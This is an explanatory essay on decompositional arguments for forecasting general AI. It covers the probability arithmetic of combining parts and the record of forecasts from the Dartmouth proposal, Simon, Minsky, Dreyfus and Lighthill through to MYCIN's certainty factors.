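# The Track Record of Decompositional Arguments in Forecasting General AI

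## What a decompositional argument claims and how to score it

A decompositional argument breaks general AI into parts, judges each part achievable, and concludes that the whole is near. General AI means a machine able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Such arguments are as old as the field. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, where artificial intelligence got its name, listed language, abstraction, problem solving and self-improvement as separate things to work on. Later forecasters instead divided general AI into fields of expertise, stages of a national research program, benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems for scoring AI systems) or amounts of computing power. The early forecasts expected too much too soon, while some recent ones underestimated progress.

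Splitting a hard question into easier ones is good practice, and people who study AI forecasts recommend it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reproduces a table of the conditions under which experts judge well. Predictions of general AI fail most of them, since the event is unique, feedback almost never comes, and the experts disagree. But forecasters can at least choose to decompose the problem, and Armstrong and colleagues think the best predictions probably come from well-decomposed models. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that a surprisingly large number of forecasters had not tried this and relied only on their own impressions.

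So a decompositional argument starts with a real advantage over a hunch. It also takes on some extra premises.

### The premises

With T for the promised date, the argument runs:

1. *Tractability premise*: each part on the list can be achieved by T.
2. *Completeness premise*: the list leaves out nothing that the whole needs.
3. *Combination premise*: the finished parts will work together as the whole.

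Therefore general AI arrives by T.

Forecasters tend to focus on tractability, because they have working results to show for it. A working demonstration of a part is good evidence, though weaker than it looks. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for many old AI forecasts, quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article on the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating a simple program that works as a first step toward real machine intelligence. Researchers who tried to take the next step usually ran into a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities to search grew far faster than the size of the problem.

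Completeness is harder to defend, because forecasters can't point to what their own list leaves out. Armstrong and Sotala describe a family of "Moore's law hence AI" predictions, in which AI arrives once computers match some property of the brain, such as its operations per second. They distinguish *grind*, work that money and effort will reliably finish, from *insight*, new ideas that nobody can schedule. A trend in computing power covers the grind, but it yields a date for AI only if the forecaster also shows that AI needs no new insight. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often omitted this step.

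The combination premise is easiest to see in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which divides the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains, weights each at 10%, and adds up the scores. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

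A plain average lets the full marks pay for the zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected to this and recomputed the totals with a generalized mean,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where the $s_i$ are the domain scores and the exponent $p$ sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores weigh more, and in the limit of very negative $p$ only the weakest domain counts. GPT-5 scores 58% at $p = 1$ (Fourati's inputs differ by a point), 0% at $p = -1$, and 24% when Fourati averages over every exponent between −1 and 1. That 24% has no special standing, because a different range of exponents would give a different number, and so would a different value for the tiny positive floor that Fourati substitutes for a zero. The dependence on $p$ is the useful part. The same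 ten scores describe a system more than halfway to the goal or one that has barely started, according to how the parts combine, and the scores themselves cannot settle which. It probably varies with the job. A machine without lasting memory can prove a theorem but will struggle to learn a trade over six months.

Neither paper predicts a date, so neither makes a decompositional argument. They supply the kind of list on which someone else could build one.

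### Four kinds of split

Forecasters have divided general AI in four main ways.

- *Abilities of mind.* Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties.
- *Stages of a project.* In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed building a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard, then one to match a baby, then a "baby Newton" that could design its own successor, and guessed 1978 for the result, as Muehlhauser reports.
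- *Tasks or benchmarks.* In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, a forecaster lists higher-than-expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, among the reasons behind a December 2024 estimate of 2032.
- *Numerical inputs.* A forecaster estimates the computing power of the brain, extends the trend in computer hardware, and reads off the year in which the lines cross.

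The weakest premise tends to depend on how the argument splits the problem. Lists of abilities usually come from psychology, which leaves a particular gap in them. The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues derive from a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds abilities by looking at how people's test scores vary together. The method would miss an ability that every healthy person has to the same degree, because it produces no variation in scores, and a machine could lack that ability. With benchmarks, a system may pass the test without being able to do the work that the test stands for. With numerical inputs, the argument depends almost entirely on the conversion from a quantity to an ability, which even a solid trend line does not justify.

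Project stages differ from the rest in their timing, because they come one after another and their durations add up.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a forecaster lists eight parts and gives each a 90% chance of arriving by T. Each one looks nearly certain. If the parts are independent, the chance that all eight arrive is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

To get back to 90% for the whole, each part would need a 98.7% chance.

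Independence is an assumption, and dropping it leaves a wide range. Each part has a 10% chance of failing. If no two failures ever happen together, they add up to an 80% chance that something fails, which leaves 20% for success. If the failures always happen together, the eight parts behave like one part and the chance is 90%. In general, for parts with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all parts}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i .$$

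The probability of the whole depends on how the parts are linked. Abilities that all depend on the same thing, such as cheaper computing, succeed or fail together, which moves the probability toward 90%. Parts that compete for the same researchers move it toward 20%. A forecaster who gives eight probabilities without saying how the parts are linked has therefore said only that the whole is between 20% and 90% likely.

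Engineers know this problem from ordinary schedules. The US Government Accountability Office's guide *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two building tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22%. One milestone in a Coast Guard ship contract had 57 tasks leading into it. If each task had independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the milestone would have had a 56% chance of being on time.

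Waiting times give a second way to see it, and for forecasts of a date a better one. The whole cannot arrive before its slowest part. Take five independent parts, each with a wait that averages 10 years and follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year stays the same however long people have already waited. Koski, in *Order Statistics for Independent Exponential Variables*, proves the result that this calculation needs. While five parts are outstanding, the next arrival takes a fifth of the average wait, or 2 years. With four left it takes a quarter, 2.5 years, then 3.3, then 5, and the last part takes the full 10:

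$$10\left(\tfrac15+\tfrac14+\tfrac13+\tfrac12+1\right) \approx 22.8 \text{ years}.$$

Someone who reasoned "every part is about ten years away, so the whole is about ten years away" would underestimate the time by more than a factor of two. The chance of having all five parts within ten years is only about 10%. On average, four of the five parts are finished after 12.8 years, when the project looks nearly done but still has ten years to go.

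This penalty comes from the uncertainty of each wait. If five parts each take exactly ten years and are worked on in parallel, they are all finished after ten years. An exponential wait is a fair model for parts that need an insight, where the effort already spent is little guide to when success will come, but a poor model for parts that need steady work. The size of the penalty therefore depends on which kind of part the list contains, and forecasters disagree about that. If the five parts must instead be done one after another, their average waits add up to 50 years.

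Alternative routes work in the forecaster's favor. If three independent approaches each have a 30% chance of reaching the goal by T, at least one succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66,$$

and the possible range, with any kind of link between them, runs from 30% to 90%. The two effects can meet in one forecast. Eight necessary parts at 70% each give about 6%. Allow every part a second, independent route that is just as promising, and each part rises to 91% and the whole to 47%. Forecasters who multiply a long chain of steps and arrive at a tiny number have often left out the second routes, as optimists leave out missing parts.

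### Scoring a case

Scoring an old forecast means answering four questions. What whole did the forecaster predict, and by when? When did each part arrive? Did the whole follow? If not, which premise failed?

If a part is still missing at the promised date, the tractability premise failed. If every part arrived on time but the whole did not, either the completeness premise or the combination premise failed. The list was incomplete if engineers had all the listed parts and then had to invent something that was not on it. Combination failed if they had everything they needed but could not get the parts to work together. These two failures are harder to tell apart, and some cases fit both, because anyone can describe whatever was needed to join the parts as one more missing part. The whole, or most of it, can also arrive without a part that everybody thought essential. That counts against the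 missing-part argument, which holds that general AI is far off because some necessary part is absent or because many steps must all succeed.

Scoring starts with checking that the forecaster made the argument at all. Armstrong and colleagues separate dated predictions from scenarios (if this happens, that will follow), plans (if someone carries out these steps, they will succeed) and general claims about the field. They class the Dartmouth proposal as a plan. A plan with no date for general AI cannot have missed a deadline, whatever people later said about it. Armstrong and colleagues also advise restating a vague prediction in a form that events could contradict, and identifying its author's unstated assumptions. They warn against using the restatement to exaggerate a claim one dislikes. This is a temptation with decompositional arguments because a critic has to supply two of the three premises.

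Some targets are too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether that would include a program that does well only on IQ tests, or a chess champion. Old forecasts also seldom came with a stated confidence, and a wrong prediction held at 55% is a much smaller mistake than one held at 95%. General AI is no better defined than the machines of 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues call the term "a constantly moving goalpost", and Burnell and colleagues complain that without a clear way to measure progress people fall back on subjective claims. The only fair remedy is to score each forecast against its own definition where it has one, even if that means a forecast that promised little counts as correct.

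Hindsight distorts the last question, about which premise failed, more than the others. Once a part has turned out to be hard, its difficulty seems like it should have been obvious. Armstrong and colleagues suggest judging a forecast by what people knew when it was made, and using the original text because forecasters misremember their predictions in their own favor. They find that the Dartmouth proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available in 1955, so a premise that turned out false may still have been reasonable at the time.

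The choice of cases also matters. Muehlhauser notes that people cite a few old successes to show that long-range forecasting works, or a few old failures to show that it is hopeless. Most of the famous AI forecasts are famous because they failed, and Muehlhauser found that retellings commonly exaggerate them. They were also more optimistic than was typical at the time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, compares six public statements from before 1980 with a 1972 survey of computer scientists in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. All six statements put human-level AI less than 30 years away, while the survey's median answer was 50 years. That median is rough because the survey offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, but the respondents outnumbered the six public optimists about ten to one.

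### The general record as a baseline

One way to guard against hand-picked cases is to check how dated AI forecasts have done in general, whatever their method. The usual source is a collection that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which give a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year: the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year given a 50% probability if there was one, or the median expert's estimate if the source reported a group. They used the forecaster's date unchanged if it was only for a lesser or greater kind of AI.

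The predicted dates vary widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even when Armstrong and colleagues leave out dates beyond 2100. More than a third of the predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years after the date of writing, near enough to matter but too far off to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and colleagues found little support for the "Maes-Garreau law", which says that people predict AI for just before their own deaths. Of the 55 predictions that could be checked, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

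The paper became best known for a different claim, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, but that claim rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet has a column for "expert authority", one of eight labels for how a forecaster reached a prediction, but no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. The label applies to 62 entries, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper. An AI researcher who argued from a model was therefore counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

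Armstrong then recounted by occupation, and Grace published the figures:

| Forecasters | Predict AI in 10–25 years | Predict AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though the numbers in each are small. Researchers who worked on general AI were twice as likely as their colleagues to place it 10 to 25 years away, which may reflect knowledge or just who chooses that work. The table cannot show who was right. With the error corrected, the dataset no longer supports the claim that expertise is worthless here, but it doesn't support the opposite claim either.

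A second inference also fails. Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed were spread much like the whole set, and took this as a sign that current forecasts shared the old faults. AI Impacts points out that by 2012 a forecast could have failed only if it was made early or had a short horizon, so selection makes the failed forecasts an unrepresentative sample of the earlier ones. If the failed forecasts still resemble the full set, the later forecasts must have been distributed differently from the earlier ones.

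The sample is itself skewed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* keeps 65 predictions after removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries that were not about general AI. Muehlhauser traces about 70% of those to the earliest AI scientists, one close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews. People who volunteer a date in public also tend to name one roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey.

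The dataset therefore gives no success rate. Its median predicted date is 2030, so about half of the predictions have yet to come due. The clustering at 15 to 25 years is also weaker evidence of error than it seems. If the wait is exponential, as in the earlier calculation, a forecaster can consistently say "twenty years" in both 1990 and 2010, because the remaining wait has the same distribution however many years have passed. The baseline does show that people looking at the same field disagreed widely, with a spread of a quarter-century in their predictions. A decompositional forecast has to be more informative than that to justify its extra premises.

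The early record was better for single parts. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored an expert survey's forecasts of AI milestones and found that the experts had predicted six too early and six too late, mostly by small margins.

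## The Dartmouth proposal and the predictions of 1957 to 1970

### What the proposal promised

In August 1955, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth studying machine intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) began with the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It proposed trying to get machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. It then listed seven topics: computers, language, "neuron nets" (networks of simulated nerve cells), the theory of how large a calculation must be,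 self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thinking.

The Dartmouth proposal made a modest prediction, that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the four tasks in a summer. It gave no date for general AI and did not claim that the four tasks together amounted to it. It introduced its seven topics as "some aspects" of the problem, which leaves room for others, and acknowledged that its ideas on some of them were undeveloped. Nobody had precisely formulated its idea of language as words governed by rules, or worked out any examples. It suggested that creative thinking might be ordinary competent thinking plus some guided randomness, but called this conjecture "clearly incomplete". It gave self-improvement three sentences. Its boldest claim was that, although existing computers might be too slow and small to simulate the higher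 functions of the brain, the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of them.

The Dartmouth proposal does not include the completeness or combination premises, and it states the tractability premise only as a claim about what is possible in principle. Nothing in the text supports retellings in which the founders expected to solve AI in one summer.

McCarthy recalled fifty years later that the 1956 meeting had not lived up to his expectations, mainly because "AI is harder than we thought", a remark Muehlhauser takes from Nils Nilsson's history of the field. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* credits the meeting with the birth of the field but names no particular result. The best-known program of those years, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs in mathematical logic. It came out of work that the computer scientist Allen Newell had begun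 in the autumn of 1955, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), so it can't be credited to the workshop.

### Predictions with dates

Armstrong and colleagues note that in 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had already estimated that by 2000 machines would pass for human in conversation 30% of the time, in what is now called the Turing test. Newell and his collaborator Herbert Simon chose much nearer dates. In November 1957, Simon read a talk he and Newell had written to a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. They published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), and the Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon listed working parts as evidence. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. The Logic Theorist found proofs,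 another program designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played a fair game of checkers, and the ILLIAC computer in Illinois composed music. He warned that such examples were "still very few", then made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, when a program settled the Robbins problem in algebra; AI systems have proved far more important results in the 2020s |
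| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | Hard to score, since Simon did not say which critics or how many |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | Computer models did change psychology, but "most theories" went too far |

The two predictions that can be scored clearly each came true about thirty years late. Simon also made a more general claim. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is close to a decompositional argument: three abilities already exist in simple form, and they will grow to cover everything the mind does. Simon gave his four specific predictions ten years but set no date for the general claim, so it can't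 have missed a deadline.

In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like general AI, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep many jobs through comparative advantage. That doesn't quite justify the doubt, since people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines do better. Suppose a machine does accounts fifty times as fast as a clerk but lays bricks only twice as fast as a bricklayer. It can be more profitable to put the machine on the accounts and leave the bricks to people, even though the machine is better at both. Simon's sentence is therefore still a forecast of roughly general AI by 1980, and it was wrong. The rest of the passage does show that he didn't expect machines to take all the work.

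In it, Simon also predicted that people would hold on longest to jobs that involve dealing with rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, to some unstructured problem solving, and to face-to-face services. For manual work, at least, he was roughly right about the order in which jobs would be automated, though his dates were badly wrong.

Minsky came closest to making the full argument. In a 1967 book he listed early machines that played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language. He wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The word "compartments" implies that intellect divides into parts, that machines master them one after another, and that the problem is nearly solved when few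 are left. By the 1990s, about a generation later, computers had mastered chess but could not hold an open conversation or reliably recognize everyday objects, so the tractability premise failed before anyone could test the other two.

Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast of the period. In a 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser could not find. The article is also suspect because Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described a machine that could explore the moon for months when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the team was switching computers during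 Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything.

Minsky later said that he had really shared McCarthy's view at the time, that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. The evidence for this is no stronger than the evidence for the quotation, since the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. The *Life* forecast should be treated as part of the history of journalism rather than as one of Minsky's predictions.

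### Chess and the core of intellect

Much of the early confidence rested on one part of intelligence, the ability to play chess. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behavior. The researchers thought chess was as good a place as any to isolate these principles, and that anyone who understood great chess would have reached the core of human intellect and could apply the same principles elsewhere.

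If mastering chess had been enough for general intelligence, the completeness premise would have been easy to satisfy, because the list of required abilities would have needed only one item. Feigenbaum and McCorduck point out that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess, which should have raised doubts at the time. Deep Blue mastered chess in 1997, but this led to very little progress toward general AI, because its strength came from fast search and an evaluation of positions that people had tuned for chess.

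### How many people shared the optimism

The British AI researcher Donald Michie ran the 1972 survey with the 50-year median. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later (the total is 101% because of rounding). Michie did not ask them how sure they were.

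The first group's prediction had failed by 1992, and the second group's deadline passed in 2022. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain test of general AI. By that measure, the least optimistic group was the most accurate. The field had already had several disappointments by 1972, so nobody can say how much of the caution dated from the 1960s.

Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, was one clear sceptic. On a 1961 panel he said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function and large groups of components did the work together. He thought inventing one would take "very penetrating insights". In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Minsky said on the 1961 panel that he doubted an IBM 704 with more memory could match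 a person in fairly broad areas, but that he could not rule it out. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.

### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fullest case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had recruited him to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led there (Brey, 2001). He examined game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that progress in the first three had stalled after an early success.

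His examples included Newell and Simon's chess program, which had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. The Logic Theorist used heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search, and its makers thought people used them too. It had proved 38 of 52 theorems, but the logician Hao Wang then wrote a program without heuristics that proved all 52 in under five minutes. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but they were not. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years and had learned mostly that syntax and meaning were harder than anyone had suspected.

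The translation case shows how the first-step fallacy works. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, saw researchers solve a large number of problems in the first year and conclude that a working system was close. They had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Researchers naturally solve the easy problems first, so the number solved was a misleading measure of progress. Dreyfus joked that if any movement toward a goal counts as progress, the first man to climb a tree made progress toward the moon.

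The joke assumes something that Dreyfus still had to prove, that no path leads on from the treetop. For this he argued that people process information in three ways that a digital computer can't:

- *Fringe consciousness.* A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece, and only then starts to count out moves.
- *Telling the essential from the accidental.* People see which facts matter to a problem, whereas the programs of the day got that distinction from their programmers.
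- *Tolerance of ambiguity.* The meaning of a word depends on its context, and the context is made of other words. A program that has to settle each meaning exactly would need to settle all of them before it could settle any.

From these he derived a forecast for each kind of task, which makes his report unusually easy to score.

| Kind of task | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast for digital computers | Outcome |
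|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Word-by-word translation | Programmable | Correct |
| Simple formal | Checkers, elementary logic | Programmable | Correct |
| Complex formal | Chess, go | Only slight progress | Wrong: chess in 1997, go in 2016 |
| Non-formal | Real translation, riddles, distorted patterns | Impossible | Wrong: readable translation by 2014, fluent language in the 2020s |

Dreyfus's short-term predictions were all correct. Simon's deadline passed without a computer becoming chess champion or proving an important theorem, and the programs of the time could not handle ambiguity and context, as Dreyfus had argued. Muehlhauser finds the critique largely correct and for roughly the right reasons, and Armstrong and colleagues call it astoundingly prescient for an outsider. Dreyfus was wrong about the long term, concluding that the boundary of what computers could do "is near" and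 that truly intelligent machines would have to be non-digital.

Muehlhauser suggests a more charitable reading of Dreyfus, in which "digital computer" often meant only a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. That reading fits some passages, but not the one about future machines that might master the non-formal tasks, where Dreyfus writes that "such machines could not be digital computers".

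Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, criticized this weakness in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that whenever one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that no algorithm could succeed, and that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert also reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press. Papert was right on the long-range question. But he also denied that the field had stalled, and said that apparent stagnation was normal in a maturing science. The next decade did not support this view.

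### The combinatorial explosion

Whether a bigger computer would help depends on how fast the search grows. If every position offers $b$ moves, looking $d$ moves ahead means examining about $b^d$ positions. In chess $b$ averages roughly 35. For a computer that examines a million positions a second, the times are:

| Moves ahead (counting both sides) | Positions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
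| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

A computer a thousand times faster can search only about two moves further in the same time. A heuristic that cuts the 35 moves to the 6 most promising helps far more, because searching ten moves ahead then takes a minute. But Dreyfus noted that a rule strict enough to stop the growth may also discard the winning move.

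The mathematician James Lighthill based his criticism of the whole field of AI on this problem. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's view, and he spent two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) applied the combinatorial explosion to knowledge bases, stores of facts and rules from which a program draws conclusions. A program that reasons by combining facts has about a million possible combinations to consider with 20 facts and about a trillion with 40. This is why programs that worked on a small scale failed when their makers enlarged them. Lighthill found that programs did well only when people had built in detailed knowledge of one narrow subject, the approach that expert systems later took.

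Terry Winograd's program at MIT, the most admired of the day, could converse in English about colored blocks on a table. Lighthill praised it warmly but had the same reservation about it, predicting that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose any extension to a much wider subject.

Lighthill's report contributed to a loss of confidence that held back British AI for almost a decade. In a published reply, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected that basic research on the mechanisms of intelligence had its own aims, and that Lighthill had misdescribed it as a mere bridge between automation and brain science. Lighthill did well as a forecaster, partly because he refused to look past 2000. He reported that people who studied the field thought it unrealistic to expect the 20th century to produce a general system that could learn and handle a large knowledge base, and no such system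 appeared. Some of his correspondents in 1972 still expected an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s.

His predictions about individual parts were less accurate. He thought machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach", yet banks were using it on checks in the 1990s. Those machines learned from examples, which his general argument also failed to account for. The combinatorial explosion stops a program that has to try combinations, but a trained neural network does not list the possible readings of a sentence. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it can produce an answer with a fixed amount of calculation for each word, which shifts most of the computation into training.

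### Was the plan reasonable but wrong?

Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth proposal was reasonable when written but "very wrong". They have good grounds for calling it reasonable. The organizers had built working machines and programs, so they had direct feedback on what computers could do, and they already knew that trying every possibility was hopeless. But there was one warning sign in 1955. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who thought such a machine was nearly enough had to believe that most of the brain's activity was waste.

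"Very wrong" is harder to defend, because the organizers claimed very little about difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues say that the tasks turned out much harder than the organizers claimed, but also find no excessive optimism in the full text. The mistake they describe is real, but the whole field made it. Researchers judged how hard a task was by how hard it felt. Arithmetic and logic feel harder than seeing and walking, and computers had already mastered arithmetic, so seeing and walking looked easy to automate.

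High-level reasoning takes very little computation, while perception and movement take enormous amounts, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Lighthill had seen it in the robot laboratories, where researchers struggled to give machines the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn. A forecaster who divides intelligence into parts and assumes the opposite will call the wrong parts easy, and may leave some off the list because they don't feel like intelligence.

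In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues added that nobody had yet completed any of the Dartmouth tasks. That is out of date.

- *Using language.* Large language models, neural networks trained to predict text, did this in the early 2020s. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the ten-domain test.
- *Forming abstractions.* Two pattern-recognition researchers whom Dreyfus quotes complained in the early 1960s that no program could generate its own features, the properties by which it tells one pattern from another. Image-recognition networks have done so routinely since about 2012.
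- *Solving problems reserved for humans.* This happened piece by piece, with chess in 1997, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, go in 2016 and new mathematics in the 2020s.
- *Self-improvement.* This is only partly done. Programs have taught themselves go and chess by playing against themselves, and AI models now write much of the code used to build their successors. But people still direct that work, and GPT-5 scored zero on retaining what it learns in use.

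Apart from Deep Blue, which won by search, most of this came from one item on the 1955 list, the neuron nets. McCarthy and colleagues had reported considerable work and partial results on these, and thought the problem needed more theory. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe early AI as a contest between two schools, one that took problem solving as its model and used logic, and one that took learning as its model and used statistics. The logic school was ahead at first, and the learning school lost nearly all its funding after Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that simple neural networks had severe limits. A forecaster who judged each part of the list separately would have missed that work on neuron nets would lead to several of the other parts.

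Machine capacity also proved to be a major obstacle, contrary to the organizers' remark, because neural networks of the kind they had in mind became useful only with computers millions of times faster. Their founding conjecture was half confirmed. Machines now simulate many features of intelligence, but nobody first described those features precisely. Engineers described a procedure for learning, and the networks learned the rest from examples.

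## Expert systems: one field of expertise at a time

Since 1965 a group at Stanford University had followed the one approach that Lighthill found successful, building detailed knowledge of a narrow subject into each program. Programmers got this knowledge by questioning specialists, and Edward Feigenbaum, one of the group's leaders, later named the programs expert systems. By the early 1980s large companies were building their own. Expert systems also suggested a new way to divide general AI, by profession instead of by ability, so that each field became a separate task with its own experts to interview.

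### From a blood culture to a drug

Stanford researchers built the expert system MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. Its medical knowledge took the form of if-then rules, 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, works through this one:

*If* the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), *and* it is rod-shaped, *and* it grows in air, *then* there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria.

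The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that the specialist attached to the rule. It measures strength of belief and is only loosely based on probability.

MYCIN works backward from a goal, as van Melle explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. To find out what kind of organism a feverish patient has, the program collects every rule whose conclusion bears on that question. The rule above requires the organism's shape, so finding the shape becomes a smaller goal with its own rules. When the rules can't supply a fact, the program asks the doctor. The doctor can type WHY at any question to see the rule the program is trying to apply.

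Suppose the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape is likely (0.8) and growth in air is less so (0.6). MYCIN treats a set of conditions joined by "and" as only as certain as the weakest, and multiplies that figure by the rule's own factor:

$$\min(1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6) \times 0.8 = 0.48.$$

If a second rule supports the same conclusion at 0.4, the program combines the two with the formula $X + Y(1-X)$, which gives $0.48 + 0.4 \times 0.52 \approx 0.69$. The second rule closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty. MYCIN then lists the organisms that are likely, or dangerous enough to matter, and looks for drugs that cover them. In van Melle's sample consultation, gentamicin alone covered all four candidate organisms.

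*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by MYCIN's makers, describes many of the known faults in this arithmetic. Weak evidence adds up too quickly. Ten rules at 0.2 each bring a conclusion to 0.89, even if all ten reflect much the same fact. The factors also mix how likely an organism is with how dangerous it would be to miss. The bacterium *Pseudomonas* gets extra weight in burn patients because it often kills them and resists most common antibiotics. These faults did little harm in MYCIN's own field, where the aim was to cover a group of plausible organisms, but they made the numbers hard to reuse elsewhere.

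### The knowledge principle

Feigenbaum explained the success of such programs with the knowledge principle. According to this principle, as stated in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987), a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific things it knows about that task, and how it reasons matters much less. Feigenbaum gave an example in his 2003 essay *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*. Stanford's mathematics department held some of the most powerful reasoners in the world, but in a medical emergency he would have wanted colleagues to rush him to the medical school.

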